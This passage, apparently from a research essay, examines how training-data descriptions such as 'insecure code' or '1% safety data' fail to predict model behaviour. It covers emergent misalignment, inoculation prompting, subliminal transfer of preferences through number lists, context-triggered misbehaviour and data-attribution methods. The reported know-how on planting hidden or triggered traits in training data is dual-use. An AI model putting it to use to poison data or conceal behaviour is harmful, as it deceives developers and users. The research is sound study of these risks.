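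According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards for their interesting answers, but only 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o's rate rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled programming tasks.

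The original study also included two control datasets, neither of which made the models broadly misaligned. The first paired the same requests with secure code. The second kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on secure programming. This second dataset has the same assistant responses as the original one, so "6,000 examples of insecure code" describes both equally well. Betley and colleagues suggested that the stated purpose matters because it explains the insecure code without implying that the assistant is malicious.

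Dubiński and colleagues retested the educational dataset by training GPT-4.1 on it with seven different seeds. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the average rate was 7.1% when the same questions were presented as material for a class. The class wording alone doesn't explain this result, because models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. For GPT-4o, the rate with the class wording was only 0.3%. The educational reason therefore prevented almost all misalignment in GPT-4o, but in GPT-4.1 it partly confined misalignment to conversations that resembled the training data.

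### Base models and training length

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the original experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights. They asked each model to complete 240 unfinished sentences and had another model rate the completions from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned). To control for any damage from fine-tuning itself, they compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed a sentence about being betrayed by a friend with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described confronting the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

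GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models did with both seeds tested. DeepSeek-V3.1's average rating was 3.1 points lower with one seed and 4.4 points lower with the other, while Qwen3-235B's was about one point lower with each. Three more models became misaligned with only one seed. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only above 200 billion weights, but this is unlikely to be a general threshold, since others have found emergent misalignment in Qwen models with 32 billion.

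The misalignment also appeared late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model several times during the run and looked for the last version without significant misalignment. In the seven runs where misalignment eventually appeared, that version had already learned 93% of the insecure coding skill on average. For DeepSeek-V3.1, that version came after 8 of 40 updates. A claim about the effect of insecure code therefore needs to specify the base model and the length of training, even when the dataset is the same.

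### The share of clean data

A developer who suspects that some training data is bad might dilute it with good data. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. On the standard questions, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, which suggests that 10% good data is enough.

They then asked the same questions with an instruction to write the answer inside Python code. With 90% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o's rate was 25.0%, and with 20% it was still 22.3%. GPT-4.1's rates were 43.3% and 31.2%. Raising the share of clean data from 10% to 80% therefore removed only a small part of the misalignment that appears in programming contexts.

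The order of the data mattered more. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 clean examples, its rate with the Python instruction was 0.41%. If they used all 6,000 insecure examples, insecure code made up 37.5% of the total. Mixing the data in that proportion would probably have produced a rate between 22% and 25%, since the average rate rose steadily with the share of insecure code. The two experiments may have used different amounts of data, but this is unlikely to explain a fifty-fold difference.

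Clean data can also differ from the bad data in ways that teach the model when to misbehave. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 20% fish recipes containing a poisonous ingredient and 80% harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. Because only the fish recipes were poisonous, the model could learn to behave harmfully when fish came up.

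### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

If a stated reason can limit emergent misalignment, a developer could add one deliberately. Two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* proposed this in October 2025 (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025). In inoculation prompting, the developer trains the model on examples with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

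In their first experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both traits. Two other runs used the same answers but added an instruction to the start of every training example. When the instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new requests in English, often in capitals. With an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

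Their explanation is that the instruction makes the unwanted trait more probable, which leaves less error for training to correct. A model that normally writes English gives Spanish answers a low probability, so training on them makes large changes that affect its language everywhere. If an instruction has already made Spanish likely, the changes are smaller. The capital letters remain improbable, so the model still learns them.

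They tested the explanation by first teaching a Qwen model that a character called Alice speaks German and one called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on German answers. The model also began to speak German as Bob when these answers came with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", but it still spoke Spanish as Bob when they came with "You are Alice". Without the first stage of training, "You are Alice" did not keep the German from spreading. The same examples with the same instruction can therefore have different effects, depending on what the base model has already learned. The result was weaker in a version where Alice wrote in capitals.

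The method also works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code training examples. When tested without that instruction, the trained models gave almost no misaligned answers, although they still wrote insecure code. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a nearly identical placebo that mentioned writing code and not the errors did not. Tan and colleagues think the educational dataset works in the same way, because it also provides a context in which insecure code is expected.

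Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation prompting on code that cheats on its tests, agreement with a user's mathematics, misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, and toxic forum replies. In their experiments, the instructions that brought out a trait most strongly before training also tended to suppress it best afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. This supports the surprise explanation. But although none of the instructions made the base version of Qwen 2 cheat before training, several still reduced cheating afterwards. Either an instruction can change probabilities without changing visible behaviour, or something other than surprise is involved.

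### Where inoculation fails

Small changes in the instruction's wording can greatly change how well it works. Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced excessive agreement much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". In the insecure-code experiments, "You are malicious" almost eliminated emergent misalignment, but "You are evil" was much less effective. Wichers and colleagues also have preliminary evidence that longer training weakens the protection. In two of the six models they tested, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when a user asked it to.

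Inoculated models can also keep the unwanted trait and show it only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, and 3,000 harmless examples. After ordinary training, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when asked in that format. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training examples suppressed this in nine of ten runs. But when the test prompt included the same instruction, those models called themselves Hitler almost every time. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the behaviour back in many cases. With a different inoculation prompt, the behaviour returned only when the test prompt was very similar, so "inoculated data" is itself a coarse description.

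Later work has found the same weakness in other versions of the method. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) built its instructions around an invented word that marks a quarantined setting, and prompts that mentioned quarantine raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that replacing some of the bad answers that accompany the instruction with clean ones is a partial remedy. This reduced misbehaviour under the instruction in every set-up, but it also raised the share of clean data, so the pairing of instruction and clean answer may not explain the whole reduction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) points out that some test prompts bring out a trait in untrained models too, so researchers should correct for this before attributing the trait to the training.

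The source of the answers can matter as well. Dubiński and colleagues collected confident but false answers to 6,000 trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asks for obviously incorrect answers. They trained GPT-4.1 on either its own answers or Qwen3-32B's, with the same questions and prompt. When they tested the models with that prompt, 11.6% of answers were misaligned after training on GPT-4.1's own answers, and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. In a similar experiment, training on a model's own answers reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B. For these two models, misalignment was higher when the model assigned a lower probability to the training text. That probability may be more informative than which model wrote the text.

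### Number lists that transmit a preference

The clearest evidence that source can matter comes from data with no visible connection to the trait the model picks up. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains the set-up. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with, say, cats, and then have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They train a student model on these lists, which never mention cats. The student sometimes says "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

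Tan and colleagues reproduced the effect with about 30,000 number lists from a version of GPT-4.1 instructed to love owls. Training GPT-4.1 on the lists raised how often it named the owl as its favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. Someone reading the file would see only numbers. An inoculation prompt about owls blocked the effect, even when it said that the assistant hates owls, but a prompt about loving birds in general did not.

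Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes its core as a claim about the student's first update. Let δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its preference, and let J be the matrix of slopes that describes how the outputs on number lists respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, its update is

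update = η JᵀJδ.

The overlap between this update and the teacher's own change is

δ · update = η |Jδ|²,

which can't be negative. It is positive whenever the teacher's change affects its number lists at all. The student therefore moves partly in the direction that produced the preference, even though the training data consists only of numbers.

The argument depends on the shared starting weights. A student that starts from different weights has different slopes, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides the preference, so its update isn't guaranteed to resemble δ. The theorem doesn't rule out transfer in that case. It also doesn't cover a whole training run, since later updates may move in other directions.

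### Teachers and students from different models

Several experiments have tested whether preferences transfer when the teacher and student are different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained an OLMo and a Qwen model on each other's number lists and concluded that preferences about cats, dogs and tigers did not transfer in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used far more data, training a Qwen and a Llama student on the same million lists, written by a Qwen model instructed to love cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few per cent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. Most of these runs used one seed, but smaller runs with two seeds showed the same gap.

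Skills can pass to a student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher trained to count letters in words answered general instructions unrelated to counting. A student built on the same model and trained on these answers got better at counting letters. A Nemotron student, from a different model family, scored 9.5%, about the same as its control at 9.3%. Direct training on letter counting raised the Nemotron student's accuracy to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

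*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) separated the properties that make two models "the same". Some of the small Pythia models it used, each with 160 million weights, shared their initial random weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. Each student trained on number lists from a teacher with a favourite animal, and control students trained on lists from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control did, and the typical gain in those successful runs. The last row pairs Pythia with OLMo models.

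| What teacher and student share | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| initial weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| data order, not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| not even the architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The results contradict *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that a shared starting point is necessary for transfer. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that transfer between different initial weights fails in a toy model, but that this doesn't hold at a larger scale. Sharing a base model still makes transfer much stronger in the number experiments. Tang and colleagues warn that their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students'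 general language ability.

When the student instead learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, sharing a base model with the teacher gave no consistent advantage. In 13 of 30 pairs, a teacher with a different base model passed on more of the preference than one with the student's base model. A shared base model is therefore a poor predictor of transfer for this training method, though it is a useful one for the other.

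To find which property of the lists carries the preference, Tang and colleagues also generated random lists in which each number appeared as often as it does at the start of the biased teacher's lists. These retained 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. For some Pythia models, number frequencies would therefore capture much of what matters about the source. But Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers between lists greatly reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, so the numbers' order or their match with the prompts must matter in that model.

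Even the teacher's preference is a coarse variable. Tang and colleagues gave some teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents that stated it either at the beginning or at the end. The preference was about equally strong in both groups, but the teachers whose documents stated it at the beginning passed on much less of it.

### What the description has to include

These results are all consistent with the point that the way a file is produced affects the model only through the file's contents. "Written by an owl-loving model" coarsely describes patterns in the numbers that nobody has specified in any other way. The description is useful because it predicts the student's behaviour better than "30,000 number lists" does.

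The file also contains the requests and instructions, but a label such as "insecure code" describes only the responses. The base model isn't part of the file, and a difference between base models is strictly a question of external validity, not ambiguity. But some properties of the data depend on the base model, such as whether an instruction makes a trait likely or whether the student is the same model that wrote the text. A published claim about the effect of insecure code, or of a larger share of clean data, may therefore need to specify the responses, their context, their source and the model trained on them.

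One could object that this process never ends. After splitting insecure code by the stated purpose, we could split the educational examples by the course the user teaches, then by the wording of the request, and eventually by punctuation. The only unambiguous variable would then be the complete file, and a developer could learn nothing about a new dataset from any result.

But the description should include a detail only if changing it changes the outcome of interest by more than seed noise and by enough to affect a decision. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on the educational dataset write insecure code about as often as models trained on the original one, so someone predicting only how often a model will write insecure code can ignore the stated purpose, though someone predicting broad misalignment can't. Other details make little difference even to the main outcome. When students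 learned from the teacher's probabilities, a few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 distinct texts.

A better variable can also reduce the number of details needed. Instead of listing every possible inoculation prompt, a developer can measure how strongly each one brings out the trait before training. Wichers and colleagues' correlations suggest that this measurement is informative but not sufficient. When a single word such as "Behave" or "Respond" makes a large difference, the developer should report the exact sentence.

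This answer depends on knowing which outcomes matter and how to test them. On the standard questions, the educational dataset looked as harmless as secure code. There was no reason to distinguish them until Tan and colleagues, and later Dubiński and colleagues, mentioned a class in their test prompts. Dubiński and colleagues note that someone who doesn't know what is in the training data is unlikely to guess such cues. A description detailed enough for today's tests may therefore need to be subdivided later, which is possible only if the developer has kept the file.

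## Measuring the ambiguity and making the question precise

A developer can test whether a description such as "1% safety data" is precise enough by training on several datasets that fit it. For example, they could assemble three different sets of 1,000 safety examples, add each set to the same training recipe, and train several times on each with different seeds. If the outcome varies no more between sets than between seeds, the experiment gives no sign that the description is ambiguous for that outcome. If it varies much more between sets, the description leaves out something that affects the outcome. Repeating the procedure at 3% measures the effect of raising the amount and how much that effect depends on the choice of examples.

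Several of the experiments above compared realizations with only one seed each, so differences that are small relative to the seed noise are hard to interpret.

### The size of seed noise

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a safety score can change by chance. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion on two public sets of ordinary instructions, Dolly and Alpaca, using 14,624 examples from each. They trained each combination with five seeds and tested the models on 440 unsafe requests after every pass through the data. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly, the model complied with 73% of the requests for one seed and 82% for another. Five draws from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so a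 gap of 9 points suggests a standard deviation of about 4.

Part of this gap comes from testing rather than training. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a number called the temperature sets the degree of randomness. At a temperature of 0.7, one of the fine-tuned Llama models refused a request to insult foreign students in one test and complied in another. A temperature of zero removes this randomness but is less realistic. Alternatively, a developer can test each model several times at a higher temperature and average the scores.

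One of Fraser and colleagues' comparisons comes close to the test for ambiguity. They kept the questions in Dolly but replaced the answers with ones written by the Llama model, then trained with five seeds again. These models complied with far fewer unsafe requests than those trained on the original answers, and the same was true for Alpaca. The description "fine-tuned on the Dolly questions with harmless answers" is therefore ambiguous for harmful compliance, at least in this small model.

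### Separating the two kinds of spread

Averages over a few seeds still contain some noise, so datasets with identical effects will seem to differ slightly. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how to correct for this. Let F(S) be the average outcome for dataset S over all possible seeds, and suppose a researcher trains with R seeds on each dataset. Then

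variance of the observed averages = variance of F(S) + seed variance / R.

The researcher can estimate the seed variance by comparing runs on the same dataset. They can then divide it by R and subtract the result from the variance of the observed averages to estimate the variance due to real differences between datasets.

Vary and colleagues applied this to three small models, which they retrained on many random subsets of a single training set. The outcomes were the models' outputs on individual test items, and the ratios below are medians over those items. The last column is calculated from the ratio.

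| Model and task | Seed variance divided by variance between subsets | Share of the variance between single runs due to the subset |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, classifying images | 3.43 | 23% |
| BERT, matching questions to answers | 0.19 | 84% |
| GPT-2, predicting text | 0.39 | 72% |

With one run per subset, seed noise would cause most of the variation in the image classifier, while the data would cause most of it in the two language models. A developer can't assume that either ratio carries over to safety data and attack success rates. Subsets drawn at random from one training set probably also resemble each other more than safety sets from different sources do.

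The test needs at least two seeds per dataset, because noise can't be estimated from a single run. Beyond that, a developer with a fixed budget should usually add datasets rather than seeds. Vary and colleagues found that two seeds with the correction could match the accuracy of five-seed averages using two to five times fewer training runs.

### An invented example

Suppose a team draws safety data from three sources, A, B and C, at two amounts. It trains four times on each of the six resulting datasets, with a seed standard deviation of 4 points. All the numbers in this example are invented. The row and column headings give the average attack success rate for each dataset, and the cells show the change that someone would find by comparing one dataset at 1% with one at 3%:

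| | 3% from A (50%) | 3% from B (30%) | 3% from C (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% from A (60%) | −10 | −30 | −50 |
| 1% from B (40%) | +10 | −10 | −30 |
| 1% from C (20%) | +30 | +10 | −10 |

On average, raising the amount of safety data lowers the attack success rate by 10 points. But the change in individual comparisons ranges from −50 to +30 points, and the rate rises in three of the nine.

At each amount, the variance of the three averages is 400. Seed noise accounts for 16 / 4 = 4 of this. The remaining 396 corresponds to a standard deviation of 19.9 points between sources. If the three averages had been 42%, 40% and 38%, their variance would have been 4, and seed noise alone could explain it.

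Suppose another team took its 1% safety data from source B and its 3% from source A, and trained twelve times on each. It would find that tripling the safety data raised the attack success rate by 10 points, with a standard error of only 1.6. A team that used different sources could find the opposite just as conclusively.

If we treat A, B and C as random draws from all the sources that developers might use, and the sources at one amount as unrelated to those at the other, the standard error of the average effect is about 16 points. That is too large to establish that the average effect is negative. Using six sources with two seeds each would reduce the standard error to about 12 points with the same 24 runs.

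The diagonal of the table shows that when a team takes the additional examples from the source it already uses, the change is always −10 points. Specifying that the additional data comes from the same source therefore makes the effect of "more safety data" determinate in this example. Real results would be less uniform, but a developer who uses the same sources at both amounts can check whether the effect is at least similar for each.

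Three sources are enough to reveal a large ambiguity but not to measure it precisely. If the sources' results follow a normal distribution and their observed standard deviation is 20 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is about 10 to 126 points, and the upper end is impossible for a percentage. With ten sources, the interval would be about 14 to 37 points.

The answer also depends on which datasets the developer includes. Several random draws from one file show only how much the draw matters. The developer needs datasets from different sources to measure how much the source matters as well, and it mattered a great deal for the two public datasets in *DataRx*. The developer should choose the sources before seeing any results and include ones that other people would plausibly use.

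The test can be inexpensive for fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $17.42 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini once on Alpaca and $37.95 on Dolly, which has as many examples but more tokens. At those prices, 24 runs would cost between about $420 and $910. Few developers could afford to repeat a large pretraining run even twice, so they would have to test pretraining data on small models and assume that the result carries over to large ones.

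### Splitting the variable

If the test reveals ambiguity, the most direct fix is to replace the coarse variable with narrower ones, such as "1% bare refusals" and "1% reasoned answers". VanderWeele and Hernan warn that a study may have too few cases of each version for this to work. Model developers can create the missing cases, but the number of runs grows quickly. Three forms of response, two levels of difficulty, two sources, and the presence or absence of harmless lookalikes make 24 combinations. Testing each combination at two amounts of data, with two seeds per amount, takes 96 runs.

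Splitting also requires the developer to know which features matter. In the invented example, splitting by source works, but splitting by the month the examples were written would probably leave the spread as large as before. The developer can check whether a split helped by repeating the test on the narrower variable.

### Averaging over a selection rule

A developer who doesn't know which features matter can instead fix a selection rule and estimate the average effect of following it. VanderWeele and Hernan call the corresponding quantity the overall treatment effect. For treatments a and a*, it is

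E[Y(a, K(a))] − E[Y(a*, K(a*))],

where K(a) is the version that an individual would receive under treatment a. For training data, K(3%) is the safety set that the rule produces when a team asks for 3%. If the rule is "draw at random from this file", the developer can estimate the effect by drawing several sets at each amount, training on them and averaging the results.

This works even if nobody records or understands the differences between versions. Setting the amount and drawing the examples at random also avoids the confounding that versions can create in observational data.

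The disadvantage is that the estimate may not hold under another rule. VanderWeele and Hernan point out that the claim "treatment is on average better than control" always refers to the current way of assigning versions. Some version of the control could still be better than many or even all versions of the treatment. In the invented example, 1% from C leaves the model safer than 3% from A or B.

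A rule can also favour different versions at different amounts. Suppose source C is the best but small. A team that needs 1% has a 60% chance of taking it from C and a 20% chance each of taking it from A or B. When the team needs 3%, C usually runs out, so the chances become 60% for A and 20% each for B and C. The expected attack success rate then rises from 32% to 38%. For a team that instead favours A at 1% and C at 3%, it would fall from 48% to 22%.

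A threshold such as "exercise at least 30 minutes a day" still needs a rule for how long people below it would exercise. VanderWeele and Hernan discuss two rules that epidemiologists have used. Under the first, everyone below the threshold would exercise for exactly 30 minutes. Under the second, each of these people would get a duration drawn at random from similar people who already exercise at least that long. "Use at least 1% safety data" could likewise mean raising lower shares to exactly 1%, or replacing them with shares drawn from the recipes that already exceed 1%.

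The same idea lets us interpret comparisons between high and low scores. In VanderWeele and Hernan's example, older adults who scored above 35 on a loneliness scale from 20 to 80 later scored 2.44 points higher on a depression scale from 0 to 60, after adjustment for other differences. If nothing else confounds the comparison, this estimates the result of a trial that gives each person a loneliness level drawn at random from one side of the threshold. Nobody could run that trial, but a developer can run a similar one for data quality by drawing documents at random from each side of a quality threshold and training a model on each sample.

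Xia and Bareinboim build this kind of average into the causal model itself. They treat setting a coarse variable as a random choice among the detailed interventions that fit it, weighted by how often each one occurs in the existing circumstances. For the cheap insurance plans, the success rates are then 74% at one company and 26% at the other, and the overall rate depends on where people buy their plans. It is 50% if half the customers use each company, as their model specifies, and 59.6% if 70% use the better company, as their worked calculation assumes.

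Their coarse model also needs an arrow from the company to the claim, because the company influences which cheap plan a customer gets. For the same reason, a model that contains the share of safety data but not the examples would need an arrow from the developer to the attack success rate. Xia and Bareinboim acknowledge that other weights are possible. Weights based on existing frequencies are a natural choice for predicting what will happen if developers continue as they do now, but less so for a developer who plans to use a new source.

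### Bounds when the versions are hidden

Outsiders who compare published models often can't see the safety data. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* offers a way to reason about such cases and illustrates it with an invented golf example. On a short hole, 10% of golfers who use a putter for their second shot finish in two strokes or fewer, compared with 1% of those who use an iron. The putter may not be the reason for the difference, because good golfers are more likely to have reached the green with their first shot, and a ball on the green is easier to hole.

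The method handles these explanations in two stages. The first allows for differences between golfers and, under assumptions about how much those differences matter, gives a range of 5 to 43 percentage points for the difference between the clubs. The second subtracts K, the part of that difference due to hidden versions of the treatment, here mainly the position of the ball. The paper argues that K could plausibly be 5 points or more, in which case the putter may have had no effect.

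Suppose that models with more safety data comply with harmful requests at a rate 20 percentage points lower than models with less, after allowing for other differences between developers. Suppose also that an expert judges that better-written examples account for between 5 and 25 of those points. The effect of the amount itself on compliance then lies between a reduction of 15 points and an increase of 5. This range includes zero, so it doesn't settle whether more data helps. It is also only as good as the expert's judgement, because K has to come from knowledge of the subject and not from the data.

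A developer who can run experiments can report the range of results across realizations, such as −50 to +30 in the invented example, instead of guessing K. But an untested dataset may give a result outside that range. If a team picks sources at random, the chance that the next one gives a result outside the range of the first three is one half. Lowering that chance to 10% would take 19 sources.

### Grouping datasets by their effects

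One can start with the effects and look for a label that fits them, instead of starting with a label and asking whether its effects are uniform. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) puts two detailed states in the same group exactly when manipulating the system into either one produces the same probability distribution over outcomes. The groups are the values of a new coarse variable, whose effect can't be ambiguous because every detailed state that realizes a given value has the same effect by definition.

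They tested the idea on a simulation of 100 neurons responding to images. A horizontal bar in the image tended to cause a pulse of activity, and a vertical bar tended to cause a rhythm. Half of the neurons also produced a strong rhythm unrelated to the images. The algorithm used 10,000 images and the responses to them to estimate how likely each response was for each image. It then grouped the images with similar effects and trained a classifier to assign new images to a group. It recovered the correct groups and ignored the unrelated rhythm, which ordinary clustering of the responses would have picked up.

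For training data, the detailed states would be datasets and the outcomes would be test scores. The classifier would be the valuable part, because it could predict from a new dataset's contents which group it belongs to. But every dataset in the experiment would require at least one training run, and probably several. Chalupka and colleagues prove that, outside exceptional cases, states that look alike in observational data also have the same effect, so an experimenter needs to test only one state from each observed group. Researchers could apply this to published models if the developers had disclosed their datasets.

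A harder problem is that two real datasets almost never have exactly the same effect. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, give an invented example in which a Marlboro smoker has a 2.6% chance of dying before 50 and a smoker of other brands has a 2.4% chance. Chalupka and colleagues' definition puts them in different groups, although for most purposes both are simply smokers. We could group datasets whose effects are within some tolerance of each other, but then the groups depend on where we set the boundaries. In the invented safety-data example, the six attack success rates are evenly spaced from 10% to 60%. Bands of 20 points could reproduce the three sources or could group 3% from A with 1% from B, depending on where the bands start.

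Kinney and Watson propose grouping actions by what matters to the decision-maker. Their method assigns a value to each combination of action and outcome, then separates the actions with the highest expected value from the others. Marlboro and other brands are grouped together because smoking any of them is worse than not smoking. This suits a developer who has to choose one dataset from a fixed list, but it is less useful for learning about training data in general. If one dataset gives an attack success rate of 10%, datasets that give 20% and 60% would be in the same group. The groups would also change if the developer started to care more about false refusals.

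### Approximate models with a measured error

Researchers can also keep the coarse variable and report how wrong its predictions tend to be. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of this, the causal abstraction error, in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. In one version, the researcher picks a coarse intervention at random, then picks a detailed intervention that fits it. The researcher carries out each intervention in the corresponding model and measures how far apart the results are. The error is the average over many such trials.

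Suppose a coarse model predicts an attack success rate of 40% at 1% safety data and 30% at 3%. These predictions are right for source B and wrong by 20 points for A and C, so the average error is about 13 points, which is larger than the 10-point effect the model is supposed to describe. A developer could still use the coarse model to predict the average over many teams, but not the result for one team.

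Méloux and colleagues compared their measure with more than thirty others on ten simulated systems, including a gas, a logic circuit and a computer chip. For each system, they had a correct high-level explanation and several deliberately broken ones. In their controlled experiments, only versions of the causal abstraction error with an added check detected all six subtle failures. The check disturbs the details that the explanation treats as irrelevant and tests whether the outcome changes. To apply it to the amount of safety data, a developer could change the formatting or source of the examples while keeping their number the same.

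For most systems, 30 trials were enough to tell a correct explanation from a broken one almost every time. Simulated trials take little compute, but each trial on training data requires at least one training run. The number of trials needed also grows in inverse proportion to how often the explanation fails. If one safety set in ten made a model less safe, a team would have to train on 29 randomly chosen sets to have a 95% chance of including at least one such set.

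A low error doesn't guarantee that the coarse variable is sensible. Méloux and colleagues warn that someone could make the mapping from details to coarse values complicated enough to pass any test. A team that defined "high-quality data" as whatever had produced good models would get a low error the same way Sofia protected her prediction from Omar's experiments.

### The effects of individual examples

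Data attribution avoids coarse variables altogether by estimating how individual training examples affect a model's behaviour. In principle, one could remove an example, retrain with many seeds and compare the averages, but doing this for every example would take far too long. An influence function estimates the result from a model that is already trained:

change in test loss after removing example z ≈ (1/n) g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

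Here n is the number of training examples. The lists g_test and g_z contain the slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, for the test item and for z. H is a matrix describing how those slopes change as the weights change. If H were the identity matrix and the two lists pointed in similar directions, training on z would have lowered the loss on the test item, so removing z would raise it.

Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, take a more experimental approach. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a formula that predicts an outcome from the examples in each subset S:

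f(S) ≈ b + the sum of w_i over all examples i in S.

The weight w_i is the estimated effect of including example i. If some safety examples had large weights and others had weights near zero or of the opposite sign, the estimates would help explain why two sets of 1,000 examples have different effects.

Researchers commonly check an attribution method with the linear datamodeling score. They retrain on random subsets and calculate how well the method's predictions correlate with the actual outcomes. Seed noise lowers this score. Vary and colleagues' formula divides it by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the ratio of seed variance to variance between subsets and R is the number of seeds per subset. For their image classifier, even a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one seed per subset and 0.77 with five. A low score can therefore result from noisy training as well as from a bad method.

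The estimates can also vary between runs. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence scores for the same example are inconsistent across seeds, and proposes comparing whole distributions of scores with and without the example. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) also studies how data affects the full distribution of outcomes over training runs, and finds examples that change this distribution a lot without necessarily changing its average. A safety set might likewise leave the average attack success rate the same but make an unusually unsafe model more likely, which matters to a developer who trains only once. The paper also shows that influence functions follow from its framework without the usual strict assumptions about the loss.

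*MAGIC* (2025) points out that most attribution methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, not how a particular model would have turned out with different data. It proposes a method for the second question that keeps the random choices fixed. Determinacy corresponds to the first question because it compares probabilities, and treatment-variation irrelevance corresponds to the second because it compares outcomes for each seed. Someone choosing a recipe usually needs the average, while someone investigating why a released model misbehaved needs the answer for that model.

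### Why the effects need not add up

Knowing the effect of every example would resolve the ambiguity if the effect of a set were the sum of the effects of its members. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that the standard method for groups does add them up, which implicitly assumes that examples contribute independently. Here are two invented cases in which that assumption fails:

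| Attack success rate with | Overlapping examples | Complementary examples |
|---|---|---|
| neither example | 30% | 30% |
| only the first | 20% | 30% |
| only the second | 20% | 30% |
| both | 20% | 20% |

Two examples overlap if the model can learn the same lesson from either one. Removing one changes nothing, so their individual effects add up to zero, but removing both raises the rate by 10 points. Two examples are complementary if they have an effect only when both are present. Removing either one raises the rate by 10 points, so their individual effects add up to 20, but removing both also raises it by 10.

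Adding up the effects of individual examples can even predict impossible results. Suppose that each safety example in a pool of 100,000 lowers the attack success rate by 0.02 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The predicted drop from 1,000 randomly drawn examples would be about 20 points. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the predicted drop from the best 1,000 would be almost 290 points, although no rate can fall by more than 100. The first examples must therefore produce much of the improvement that later ones would otherwise have made.

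For each pair of examples, the interaction-aware method adds a term for the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. When choosing training data, it scores a candidate lower if its effect overlaps with those of examples already chosen. According to the paper, this substantially outperforms earlier influence-based methods. But 1,000 examples form 499,500 pairs, and pairwise terms don't capture effects that depend on three or more examples together. The interaction between jailbreak prompts and harmless lookalikes involved more than a thousand examples of each kind, so pairwise terms might miss part of it.

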